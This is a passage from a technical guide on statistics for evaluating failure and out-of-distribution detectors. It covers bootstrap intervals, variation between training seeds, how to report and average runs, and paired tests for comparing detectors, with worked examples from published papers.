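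Software offers other ways to compute an interval from the resampled results, and André and colleagues tested how reliable these methods are. They fitted smooth distributions to the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 medical classification tasks and treated those distributions as the truth. Then they drew thousands of artificial test sets and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. They ran the same kind of test on image segmentation.

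The percentile method in step 5 was the most robust. The "basic" method, which mirrors the percentiles around the original result, was almost always the worst. BCa, a corrected version of the percentile method, did better on some small samples, but it failed badly for medians, and its intervals became less reliable as the samples grew.

André and colleagues trace this failure to statistics that may not change when one data point is removed. They did not test FPR95, but its threshold is a percentile, like the median, so the percentile method seems safer for it.

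### Related test images

The formulas and the simple bootstrap assume that test images are independent, but frames from one video or scans of one patient are not. Suppose the 600 failures came from 60 videos with ten failures each, and the detector always accepted or rejected all ten failures from a video together. The evaluator would then have only 60 independent observations, and the counting error would be 6.4 points instead of 2.0.

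The remedy is to resample whole groups. *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026) draws patients with replacement and includes all of a patient's scans each time that patient is drawn. *Fallopian Tube Cytology for Exploratory Detection of Adnexal Malignancy* does the same for repeated samples from the same patient and recalculates every performance measure in each resample.

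Grouping can widen the interval considerably even when every case is a different patient. Jiang and colleagues tested Exomiser, a program that ranks genes as likely causes of a patient's symptoms, on 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases. In the 10% of cases where its confidence was highest, 29.0% of its answers were right. If those 94 or so cases were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 20% to 38%. Because many patients share a disease, Jiang and colleagues resampled by disease and got an interval of 17.7% to 42.7%. About half as many independent cases would give an interval that wide.

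### When the bootstrap has too few failures

The bootstrap can only draw failures that are already in the test set. Suppose there are 20 and all of them score far below the threshold. The FPR95 is 0% in every resample, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that works better on small samples, runs from 0% to 16%. It ignores the error in the threshold but is much more realistic. In André and colleagues' tests, the Wilson interval for accuracy was also more reliable than any bootstrap method at sample sizes of 25 or below.

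AURC has a similar problem. It is most sensitive to confident failures, but if the test set happens to contain none, no resample will contain any either, and the interval will be too narrow.

FPR95 and AUROC are undefined for a resample with no failures, so some programs need a special rule for these cases. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) discards resamples in which all answers are right or all are wrong. This is a harmless precaution, but an evaluator should check how often the rule applies. With three failures in a large test set, about 5% of resamples contain none, and with ten failures fewer than one in 20,000 do. If a run of 2,000 resamples discards more than one or two, the test set has too few failures to support a useful interval.

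Class imbalance can make intervals unreliable well before that point. When André and colleagues used the percentile method for accuracy with 50 test images, every case of badly unreliable intervals came from a dataset with unequal classes. Classes are nearly always unequal in failure detection, and they become more unequal as the classifier improves. With fewer than about 20 failures, a count such as "the detector accepted 4 of 11 failures" is more informative than a percentage with an interval that may be wrong.

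## Variation between seeds and how to show it

Retraining a classifier with a new seed changes the FPR95, even with the same detector and test images. In 2019, Corbière and colleagues tested Trust Score, a detector that compares an input's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. On a small network for handwritten digits, Trust Score had an FPR95 of 12.31%, against 14.87% for MSP. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) reported averages over five runs for the same comparison. Trust Score had 14.80 ± 2.03 and MSP 14.88 ± 1.42, so the gap fell from 2.6 points to 0.1.

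### What a new seed changes

The random choices that a seed fixes, such as the starting weights and the order of the training images, affect both the classifier's scores and its mistakes. In the running example, a second network might fail on 588 images instead of 600, and the first network would have got many of those 588 right. Each run therefore tests the detector on a different set of failures.

 

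Many detectors, such as ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout, add randomness of their own. *PWLR* (2026) measures this randomness separately for an OOD detector that uses a bank of examples generated from randomly sampled support images. The paper generated the bank three times with the classifier fixed, then repeated this with the support images fixed too. Fixing the support images substantially reduced the variation on a test with bird photographs but not on two difficult sets of OOD images, so which random step matters most depends on the data.

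Results also depend on when training stops. In *Average of Pruning*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tracked the AUROC for OOD detection while a network trained on CIFAR-10. Near the end of training, test accuracy was stable, but the AUROC still swung sharply from one checkpoint to the next. Averaging the weights over the last part of training made it much steadier. Hardware adds a little more variation, because GPUs do not always perform the operations in a calculation in the same order. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), on detecting anomalous graphs, notes that its differences between seeds include this effect.

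The spread between runs covers only the steps that the evaluator repeated:

| Repeated in each run | Kept the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's random part | The classifier | *PWLR* |
| The detector's training and its data split | A learned representation that the detector uses | *TRACE* |
| The classifier's training | The detector's formula | MSP in OpenOOD v1.5 |

The three runs in *TRACE* (2026), which detects unsafe text from language models, reuse one trained component. The paper notes that the runs do not measure how much the results would vary if that component were retrained.

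### How large the variation is

The two papers by Corbière and colleagues show which of the early results held up. The table gives each detector's advantage over MSP in points of FPR95, with negative values where MSP was better:

| Network and test images | ConfidNet, 2019 | ConfidNet, five runs | Trust Score, 2019 | Trust Score, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, handwritten digits | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
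| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 2.2 | 0.2 | −4.4 | −4.1 |
| Small convolutional network, house numbers | 2.7 | 2.3 | −3.5 | −1.8 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 4.1 | −8.2 | −5.2 |

ConfidNet kept its advantage in three of the four tests and lost almost all of it in the other. Differences between the two papers other than the seeds may explain some of the changes. The advantages that vanished also amounted to only a few failures. The 2019 rates for the fully connected network are consistent with 195 failures, of which MSP accepted 29 and Trust Score 24. The 2019 rates for the convolutional network on digits are consistent with 90 failures, of which MSP accepted five and ConfidNet three.

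Much larger variation is possible. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained networks to classify CIFAR-100 images and, at the same time, to tell them apart from a large collection of other photographs. One of the scores they tested was the confidence of the classifier part alone. Over five runs, its FPR95 for OOD inputs was:

| OOD images | Mean FPR95 | Standard deviation |
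|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.61% | 0.53 |
| House numbers | 64.95% | 5.79 |
| Smooth noise | 31.85% | 20.90 |
| Uniform noise | 81.18% | 31.58 |
| Average over six OOD datasets | 56.52% | 6.86 |

The mean FPR95 is almost the same for CIFAR-10 and uniform noise, but the standard deviation for uniform noise is 60 times as large. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the figures for uniform noise are possible only if one run had an FPR95 of about 18% and the other four had 87% or more. A paper with a single run would have reported either a fairly good detector or a useless one.

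The classifiers' accuracy did not reveal this, because it varied by only 0.19 points. The same networks had an FPR95 of 0% on uniform noise in all five runs when Bitterwolf and colleagues combined the classifier's confidence with the part of the network trained to recognise OOD images.

The OpenOOD benchmark shows how much the variation depends on the detector. Its first version reported one training run per method. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues used three, except on the full ImageNet dataset, where they used one. Most of the detectors are applied to classifiers that are already trained, so they share the same three networks. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and OOD images very unlike it, the standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.14 points for KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training images, and 0.43 for MSP. It was 5.06 for RankFeat, which modifies the network's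 internal features, and 15.51 for OpenGAN, which trains an additional network.

Cheng and colleagues report a similar contrast in FPR95. On CIFAR-10, KNN had 34.42 ± 0.58 and VOS, a training method that generates artificial outliers, had 32.90 ± 5.02. VOS has the better average, but someone who trains a single network could easily do better with KNN.

Rates at a fixed threshold can vary far more between runs than AUROC, which depends only on how the scores are ranked. In one of *TRACE*'s tests, the AUROC was 98.37% with a standard deviation of 0.08 points over three runs, while the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 6.07% with a standard deviation of 2.79 points. The scores probably shift up or down between runs, which changes how many pass the threshold but not their order. FPR95 removes the effect of this shift by setting a new threshold for every run, so it can make a detector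 look steadier than it would be with a threshold fixed before retraining.

Averaging over datasets reduces the variation between seeds. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. It scored them on a scale where random rejection gets 0 and perfect rejection gets 1. On a different kind of task from the training task, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.10 on one dataset and 0.05 for the average of three. If the datasets varied independently, 0.10 would fall to about 0.06. The paper describes the variation as low and uses it to support main results from a single seed. That is reasonable for the overall pattern, but 0.10 is a lot on this scale.

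Repeating one training recipe with different seeds also doesn't show how results vary between recipes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 OOD detectors on 56 networks trained in different ways and found that the pairing of detector and network accounted for much of the variation in AUROC. Many of the best-ranked detectors did well with some recipes and only moderately with others.

### What the number after ± means

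A result such as 14.80 ± 2.03 can have at least three meanings. The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically fall from their mean. For *n* runs, the usual formula is:

*s* = √(sum of squared differences from the mean / (*n* − 1))

The standard error, *s* / √*n*, describes how uncertain the mean itself is. A 95% confidence interval is the standard error multiplied by a factor *t*, which depends on the number of runs:

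95% interval for the mean = mean ± *t* × *s* / √*n*

With many runs, *t* is close to 2, but it is 2.78 for five runs and 4.30 for three, because a standard deviation estimated from so few runs is unreliable.

The caption of Corbière and colleagues' 2020 table says that the scores are averages over five runs but does not define the ±. For Trust Score, the three readings lead to quite different conclusions:

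| If 2.03 is | 95% interval for the mean FPR95 |
|---|---|
| The standard deviation | 12.3% to 17.3% |
| The standard error | 9.2% to 20.4% |
| Half the width of the 95% interval | 12.8% to 16.8% |

The standard deviation is the most likely reading, but readers should not have to guess.

The standard deviation can be calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by either *n* − 1 or *n* before taking the square root. Some programs, including the Python library NumPy, divide by *n* by default, which makes the result 11% smaller with five runs and 18% smaller with three. Bitterwolf and colleagues evidently divide by *n*. One of their methods had a mean FPR95 of 0.13% on uniform noise over five runs, with 0.67% in one run and therefore about zero in the other four. Dividing by five gives their published standard deviation of 0.27, while dividing by four would give 0.30. Dividing by *n*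 − 1 is better when the runs serve as a sample of all possible seeds.

The standard deviation is the most useful of the three to report, provided that the number of runs is given with it. Readers can use it to judge how much the result might vary if they train the system once themselves, and they can calculate the other two from it. None of the three accounts for the error from a finite test set, because every run uses the same test images.

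### How many runs are enough

The table shows what different numbers of runs can establish if the results are roughly normally distributed. The last column gives the 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one:

| Runs | 95% interval for the mean | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.48 *s* | 0.5 to 6.3 times *s* |
| 5 | ± 1.24 *s* | 0.6 to 2.9 times *s* |
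| 10 | ± 0.72 *s* | 0.7 to 1.8 times *s* |
| 20 | ± 0.47 *s* | 0.8 to 1.5 times *s* |

Going from three runs to five halves the width of the 95% confidence interval for the mean, so the fourth and fifth runs are well worth doing. With only three runs, the estimate of the standard deviation is very uncertain. In OpenOOD v1.5, for example, ODIN had an AUROC of 82.87% with a standard deviation of 1.85 on OOD images similar to CIFAR-10. The 95% interval runs from about 78% to 87%, so ODIN could be nearly level with MSP, which had 88.03%, or almost ten points behind it. A very small standard deviation from three runs is no more trustworthy, because three similar results can easily occur by chance.

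For failure detection on CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues' figures for MSP and ConfidNet suggest that FPR95 has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Three runs would then give an interval of ± 3.7 points, five would give ± 1.9, and about eleven would give ± 1. Five runs are a sensible minimum for networks of this size. Detectors that work on already trained classifiers can share them, so ten trained networks are enough to test any number of such detectors ten times each.

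Repeating only the detector's random part is cheaper, but it cannot replace retraining the classifier. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) introduced a detector with random starting values and tested five sets of them on each of three trained classifiers, to show that the detector adds much less variation than the classifiers do. This is a good way to separate the two sources, but it does not amount to 15 independent runs. Suppose the classifiers cause a standard deviation of 3 points and the detector 1 point. The standard error of the overall mean is then:

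√(3² / 3 + 1² / 15) = 1.75 points

Treating the 15 results as independent would give 0.82 points, less than half the correct value. More detector seeds would hardly help, because almost all of the error comes from having only three classifiers.

### Laying out the results

With few runs, the clearest table simply lists them all. Suppose the evaluator in the running example retrains the classifier and the detector four more times:

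| Run | Failures | Failures accepted | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 270 | 45.0% |
| 2 | 588 | 251 | 42.7% |
| 3 | 612 | 289 | 47.2% |
| 4 | 595 | 262 | 44.0% |
| 5 | 605 | 281 | 46.4% |

A paper could state the number of runs, the steps that were repeated and the meaning of the ± alongside the result, as in "FPR95 was 45.1 ± 1.8% (mean and sample standard deviation over five runs, each with a newly trained classifier and detector)". In this example, the 95% interval for the mean is 42.8% to 47.3%.

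Individual values are essential when results are skewed. For the confidence score on uniform noise, "81 ± 32%" suggests results spread around 81%, and the range extends to an impossible 113%. The simplest pattern that fits these figures is four runs close to 97% and one at 18%, in which case no run was near 81%. Listing the five values in an appendix would have shown the actual pattern.

*Order Matters* (2026), a paper on object detection, reports the score from every run. One of its detectors scored 48.7, 48.9 and 48.6 (mean 48.73, standard deviation 0.15). The baseline has only one value, 47.6, which is enough here because the improvement is more than seven times the standard deviation. For a small improvement, the baseline would need as many runs as the new method, because a single unlucky baseline run could account for the whole difference.

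**Averages over datasets.** When a table reports an average over several datasets, the evaluator should first average the datasets within each run, then compute the mean and standard deviation of those averages. The order doesn't affect the mean, but it greatly affects the standard deviation. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* instead squares the standard deviations of the datasets, averages the squares and takes the square root. For the scores in Bitterwolf and colleagues' table, this would give 15.7 points, while the standard deviation of the average over the six datasets was 6.86. The formula describes the variation on a typical single dataset, and its result can never be smaller than the standard deviation of the average.

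**Rounding.** Five runs are too few to justify the second decimal place in 14.80 ± 2.03. The true standard deviation could be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.8, so rounding to 14.8 ± 2.0 loses no useful information. The unrounded values belong in a data file for other researchers to use in further calculations.

Many tables show the best mean in bold, however small its lead. For the convolutional network on handwritten digits, Corbière and colleagues' 2020 table has Monte Carlo dropout in bold with 5.03 ± 0.72, ahead of ConfidNet with 5.32 ± 1.14 and MSP with 5.53 ± 1.25. These results do not establish which method is best. It is better to mark every method that a suitable test cannot distinguish from the best, or to use no bold.

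Reporting the best run instead of the mean makes any unstable method look better. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* measured this effect for 12 anomaly detectors on eight collections of graphs. Taking the best of three seeds raised the average result by 2.57 points, and nine of the detectors gained at least 2 points. For normally distributed results, the best run is expected to beat the mean by 0.85 standard deviations with three runs, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. With Trust Score's standard deviation of 2.03, the best of five runs would have an FPR95 about 2.4 points below the mean, which is almost all of the advantage reported in 2019.

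Trying more seeds improves the best result without improving the method. Choosing a run by its score on separate validation data is legitimate if a user would do the same. To measure how much the result varies, the evaluator then needs to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of run.

### Averaging curves

A plot of several runs can show a thin line for each run and a thick one for their average. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), for a machine-learning package in R, draws ROC curves this way. It averages them vertically, taking the mean TPR of the runs at each FPR.

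For FPR95, the average should be horizontal, with the mean FPR at each TPR, so that the thick line passes through the mean FPR95 at a TPR of 95%. A vertical average, with the mean TPR at each FPR, generally misses that point. Suppose two runs have FPR95 values of 17% and 67%, and in each run the scores of correct predictions and failures are normally distributed with equal spread. The mean FPR95 is 42%, but the vertical average reaches a TPR of 95% only at an FPR of 54%, so a reader comparing the plot with the table would think one of them was wrong.

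Readers can't tell from the area under the curve which average a paper used, because both averages have an area equal to the mean AUROC, so the caption should name the direction of averaging. If the plot has a shaded band, the caption should also specify whether it shows the standard deviation, the standard error or a confidence interval.

For risk-coverage curves, the natural choice is to average the risk at each coverage. The area under the averaged curve then equals the mean AURC, or the mean AUGRC if the curve shows generalized risk. Averaging may hide differences at low coverage, where a single confident failure in one run produces a tall peak. With five runs, that peak has only a fifth of its height in the averaged curve, so the thin lines are especially useful at low coverage.

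### Pooling the runs

An evaluator could combine the runs and compute a single result instead of averaging the results of separate runs. Combining the counts is mostly harmless. In the five runs above, the detectors accepted 1,353 of 3,000 failures, or 45.1%, which equals the mean of the five rates after rounding. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) explains that combining the counts is equivalent to taking a weighted average, in which a run with more failures counts for more. The two methods differ when the numbers of failures are very unequal. If a detector accepts 3 of 5 failures on one test set and 10 of 50 on another, the mean rate is 40% but the combined rate is 24%.

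Combining the scores is more likely to mislead, because scores from different networks may not be on the same scale. Suppose that in one run the correct predictions score between 0.90 and 1.00 and every failure scores 0.85. In a second run, all scores are 0.2 lower. Each run separates the two groups perfectly, so both have an FPR95 of 0%. If the evaluator pools the scores, the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions is about 0.71. All the failures from the first run score higher than that, so the pooled FPR95 is 50%.

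The same thing can happen in cross-validation, which splits the data into parts called folds and tests a newly trained network on each fold in turn. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, used five folds to test a single network and an ensemble of two on 917 images of cervical cells. They report the AURC both ways:

| System | Mean AURC of the five folds | AURC of the pooled predictions |
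|---|---|---|
| Single network | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Ensemble | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The values are in thousandths. Pooling makes the single network 60% worse and the ensemble slightly better, so the ratio between them grows from 2 to 3.6. Albzour and Lam explain that each fold has its own temperature, a constant that divides the logits before the softmax. In a two-class task like theirs, the temperature does not change the order of the confidence scores within a fold, at least for a single network, but it does change the order across folds, so a failure from a fold with high scores can rank above many correct predictions from the others.

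They rightly base their statistical comparisons on the separate folds, but their most striking result comes from the pooled predictions. The ensemble makes no mistakes until it has accepted 72.8% of the images, while the single network makes its first mistake after 18.3%. Each figure depends on where one failure falls in a ranking that mixes five networks, so the contrast is much less reliable than the difference in mean AURC, which favoured the ensemble in all five folds.

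Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, avoid the problem by computing risk-coverage curves within each fold and never ranking raw scores from different folds together. As an additional check, they pool the data after replacing each score with its percentile rank within its fold. The most confident tenth of every fold then forms the most confident tenth of the pooled list. Because the folds in their study are also equal in size, the pooled risk at any coverage is practically the same as the mean risk of the folds at that coverage.

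Converting scores to percentile ranks among all predictions does not make the pooled FPR95 match the mean across runs, because FPR95 depends on the share of correct predictions accepted. To make them match, an evaluator would have to rank each score against the correct predictions of its own run. It is simpler to compute FPR95 for each run and average the results.

Pooling raw scores makes sense if all the networks will share one threshold, for example when a hospital retrains its classifier every month but never adjusts the threshold. The differences in scale between networks then affect the system's performance, and the pooled result includes that effect.

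## Judging whether one detector beats another

Comparing two detectors requires the uncertainty of the difference between their scores. Results tables usually give a mean and a ± value for each detector, and many readers treat a difference as real if the two ranges do not overlap. This rule is unreliable because each range describes only one detector.

### Overlapping ranges

If two detectors have *n* independent runs each, with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the usual interval for the difference is:

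95% interval = difference between the means ± *t* × √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / *n*)

With five runs each, *t* is 2.31. If both detectors have the same standard deviation *s*, the interval excludes zero once the means are 1.46 *s* apart. The gap at which the printed ranges stop overlapping is different, and it depends on what the ± stands for:

| Meaning of the ± | Gap at which the ranges of two five-run results separate |
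|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.89 *s* |
| Standard deviation | 2 *s* |
| 95% interval | 2.48 *s* |

Readers who compare standard errors in this way will therefore accept differences that the runs do not support, while those who compare standard deviations or 95% intervals will dismiss some differences that the runs do support.

The five-run results of Corbière and colleagues contain examples of each outcome. The differences below assume, as before, that their ± is a standard deviation:

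| Test images | Higher FPR95 | Lower FPR95 | Ranges overlap? | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP, 49.19 ± 1.42 | ConfidNet, 45.08 ± 1.58 | No | 4.1 ± 2.2 |
| House numbers | Trust Score, 34.01 ± 1.11 | MSP, 32.17 ± 0.91 | Yes | 1.8 ± 1.5 |
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | MSP, 5.53 ± 1.25 | ConfidNet, 5.32 ± 1.14 | Yes | 0.2 ± 1.7 |

On the house numbers, MSP is better than Trust Score by more than chance would explain, even though the ranges overlap. On the digits, the runs give no reason to prefer either detector. The CIFAR-10 result depends on what the ± means. If it were a standard error, the difference would be 4.1 ± 4.9.

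Intervals for the test-set error have the same problem. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, gives a bootstrap interval for each detector's AUROC. On one set of questions, the language model's stated confidence has an AUROC of 63.6% (59.9% to 67.3%), and a method that compares several sampled answers has 70.6% (66.7% to 74.3%). The intervals overlap slightly, but the difference is about 6.9 ± 5.3 points even if the two errors are unrelated. *OpenHalDet* rightly warns readers not to use its intervals to test whether two detectors differ.

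### What pairing gains

The formula above treats the runs of the two detectors as unrelated. Often they are not, because both detectors score the same trained classifiers. Some classifiers make mistakes that are hard for any detector to catch, and both FPR95 values are then high. A paired comparison takes the difference within each classifier first, which removes this shared variation. Here are invented results for two detectors on five classifiers:

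| Classifier | FPR95 of A | FPR95 of B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 48.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 52.0 | 50.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 1.4 |
| Mean | 48.4 | 46.8 | 1.6 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.23 |

The unpaired interval for the difference is 1.6 ± 3.8, which is too wide to tell which detector is better. The paired interval uses only the last column. With five differences, *t* is 2.78, so the interval is 1.6 ± 2.78 × 0.23 / √5, or 1.6 ± 0.3. B is better on every classifier by nearly the same amount.

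*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), which proposes a procedure for testing small improvements, gives the reason in one line:

Variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when the two results rise and fall together. Readers cannot calculate it from a table of means and standard deviations. Suppose B's five values had come in the order 50.1, 43.5, 48.2, 45.6, 46.6. The means and standard deviations would be the same, but the paired interval would be 1.6 ± 6.2. Papers should report the mean difference and its interval, or list the results of every run so that readers can calculate them.

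Corbière and colleagues could have done this, since all their methods share one classifier for each dataset. Without the individual runs, a reader can work out only the extremes of the paired interval. On CIFAR-10, the interval for ConfidNet's advantage could be anything from 4.1 ± 0.2 to 4.1 ± 3.7. Even the widest interval excludes zero, so the advantage holds for new seeds however the runs are paired. On the digits, the interval could be anything from 0.2 ± 0.1 to 0.2 ± 3.0. It would exclude zero only if the correlation between the two detectors' results exceeded 0.99, which is unlikely because ConfidNet's own training adds randomness.

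A real case shows how much pairing can reveal. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of the language model BERT with different seeds and measured a gender-bias score for each. They then trained each copy a little further on sentences with the gendered pronouns swapped. The scores ran from 0.1 to 0.7 before this step and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it, so the ranges overlap heavily. But the score fell for most of the copies, by 0.16 on average, and the paired test gave p = 0.001. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.)

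Pairing is less useful when each method trains its own classifier. *When +1% Is Not Enough* pairs such runs by giving both methods the same seed, on the grounds that both will do slightly better on easy splits of the data. This works if the seed also determines the split. If the seed fixes only the starting weights and the order of the images, runs of two different training methods may soon have little in common. Sellam and colleagues treat models that do not start from the same trained copy as unpaired, and assume no correlation between them. This is cautious unless the true correlation is negative, which they consider unlikely.

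### New seeds and new test images

The paired interval of 1.6 ± 0.3 applies to new classifiers tested on the same images. It doesn't include the test-set error in the difference between the detectors, so we can't use it to judge whether B would also win on other images.

Suppose the detector in the running example competes with a second one on the same classifier, each at its own threshold for a 95% true positive rate. The 600 failures divide as follows:

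| | Second detector accepts | Second detector rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector accepts | 235 | 35 | 270 |
| First detector rejects | 25 | 305 | 330 |
| Total | 260 | 340 | 600 |

The FPR95 is 45.0% for the first detector and 43.3% for the second. The 540 failures on which they agree don't show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 60, which split 35 to 25. Such a split would be unsurprising if either outcome were equally likely (p ≈ 0.25). The standard error of the difference is about √60 / 600, or 1.3 points, and the interval is 1.7 ± 2.5 points. With a separate test set of 600 failures for each detector, the interval would have been 1.7 ± 5.6 points.

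The evaluator would need about 2,800 failures, or 47,000 test images, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the same rate of disagreement. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports a similar shortage of data in its comparison of two systems that use a language model to check an automatic scanner's alerts. The new system did better on 13 of the 20 cases where the two differed (p = 0.26). The test set had 21 false alarms, and the paper estimates that about 200 would be needed to detect a ten-point improvement in the share filtered out. It therefore claims only that the result points in a favourable direction.

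More seeds do not remove this error. Suppose the test images contribute a standard error of one point to the average difference of 1.6 between A and B. The interval for both new classifiers and new images is then about 1.6 ± 2.0, and a thousand more classifiers would not noticeably narrow it. In practice, classifiers also fail on partly different images, so the differences will rarely agree as closely as in the invented table.

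Evaluators can also mistake repeated runs for extra test data. Five runs on a test set with 600 failures do not give 3,000 independent failures. *InPars-Light* (2023), on search engines, avoids this mistake by averaging each query's score over three seeds and then running a paired test across the queries. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares networks with the brain responses of eight people and averages over seeds within each person, so the test has eight values. Both procedures test whether the average result of these particular runs would hold for new queries or people, but they do not account for variation between seeds.

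### DeLong's test and the paired bootstrap

For the AUROC, the standard paired test comes from the 1988 paper by DeLong and colleagues. As in their standard error for a single AUROC, each prediction has a share, the fraction of the opposite group that the detector ranks correctly against it. To compare two detectors, the evaluator subtracts one detector's share from the other's for every prediction. The variance of the difference in AUROC is then approximately:

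(variance of the failures' differences) / *n*(failures) + (variance of the correct predictions' differences) / *n*(correct)

Dividing the difference in AUROC by the square root of this variance gives a *z* value, and a value beyond ±1.96 corresponds to p < 0.05. The gain from pairing depends on the correlation between the two AUROC estimates. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* explains that this correlation affects both the power of the test and the sample size it needs. If both estimates have a standard error of 0.46 points, as in the running example, the interval for the difference is ±1.3 points at a correlation of zero and ±0.6 at a correlation of 0.8. A fifth of the images would therefore give the same precision at a correlation of 0.8 as the full set gives at a correlation of zero.

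According to *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, DeLong's test treats the two trained models as fixed and accounts only for variation from random sampling of the test set. A small p-value from one trained classifier therefore does not show that the same detector would be better after retraining. The test also requires both detectors to have the same positives and negatives. In failure detection, this means they must share a classifier, because two classifiers can fail on different images.

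The paired bootstrap works for any measure. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) describes the essential step, which is to apply the same resampled indices to both models. The rest works as for a single detector, except that the evaluator records the difference between the two FPR95 values in each resample and takes the interval from the percentiles of these differences.

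If the detectors have different classifiers, each detector keeps the failure labels from its own classifier. The procedure also includes the error from estimating the thresholds, which McNemar's test treats as given.

The same differences give a two-sided p-value. With *B* resamples, the evaluator counts how many differences are at or below zero and how many are at or above it, and takes the smaller count:

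p = 2 × (1 + smaller count) / (*B* + 1)

With 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 2/1001, or about 0.002. A paper that reports "p = 0" from a bootstrap has left out the correction. *pROC* instead divides the observed difference by the standard deviation of the resampled differences and reads the p-value from a normal distribution.

### Resampling seeds and images together

The Multi-Bootstrap, designed by Sellam and colleagues, accounts for both sources of error. In each round, it resamples both runs and test examples with replacement. For two detectors on five shared classifiers, it would draw five classifiers and 10,000 images, compute each detector's FPR95 for every drawn classifier on those images, and average the differences between the detectors. If each detector has its own classifiers, it draws the runs separately for each detector but uses the same images for both.

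Their second comparison shows why this matters. They trained 25 new copies of BERT on the swapped pronouns from the start and compared them with the copies that had received only the short extra training. The bias score was lower by a further 0.06 or so. They tested this difference in three ways:

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Only the seeds | 0.005 |
| Only the test examples (60 occupations) | 0.053 |
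| Both | 0.132 |

The evidence for an improvement is weak when both sources of variation are included, mainly because there are only 60 occupations. Looking only at variation between seeds would have made the improvement seem clear.

Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works for measures that are averages over test examples, such as accuracy, and conjecture that it extends to others, including the area under the ROC curve. It should also work for FPR95 if many predictions score near the threshold. The number of runs is a greater concern. Sellam and colleagues had 25, but a bootstrap of only five runs understates the variation between seeds. For the mean of five differences, a simple percentile interval is more than a third narrower than the interval based on *t* and would contain the true mean only about 85% of the time. *When +1% Is Not Enough* uses a corrected bootstrap, BCa, on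 its differences between seeds, but no correction can make up for having too few runs. With five or fewer, the *t* interval is safer for variation between seeds, and the evaluator can report a bootstrap interval for the test images beside it.

### Tests on a handful of runs

Many papers use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead of the *t*-test because it does not assume normally distributed differences. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If neither detector is better, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so five pairs give 2⁵ = 32 equally likely combinations of signs. The two most extreme are all positive and all negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625.

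A two-sided Wilcoxon test on five runs can therefore never reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the improvement. In the invented example, B wins all five times and the test gives a p-value of 0.0625, while the paired *t*-test gives about 0.0001. The *t*-test's p-value is lower because the test assumes normality, which five values are too few to check. With six pairs, the lowest possible Wilcoxon p-value is 0.031. A one-sided test can also reach 0.031 with five pairs, but it is valid only if the evaluator chose the direction before seeing the results.

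Cross-validation folds cannot replace independent runs, because their training sets overlap. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this overlap in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*. They trained the same algorithm on two copies of a dataset, each with the same share of its labels scrambled at random, so that neither copy had a real advantage. A test at the 5% level should then find a difference in at most 5% of trials. With ten folds, the paired *t*-test and the Wilcoxon test found one in about 19% of trials, and in 77% when the cross-validation was repeated 30 times. DeLong's test gave similar rates, 21% and 77%, on the dataset where they tried it. Of the 210 published studies they examined, 97% had used tests that ignore the overlap.

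A simple remedy is the corrected resampled *t*-test, which replaces 1 / (number of folds) in the variance of the mean difference with 1 / (number of folds) + (test size / training size). This makes the standard error 45% larger for ten-fold cross-validation, and almost six times as large for 30 repetitions of it. Zeng and colleagues found that the corrected test still gave somewhat too many false positives in one of their two kinds of simulation. They prefer their own test, SHARP, which repeatedly splits the data into two halves and cross-validates within each, but they recommend the corrected *t*-test when data are scarce.

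### Many detectors at once

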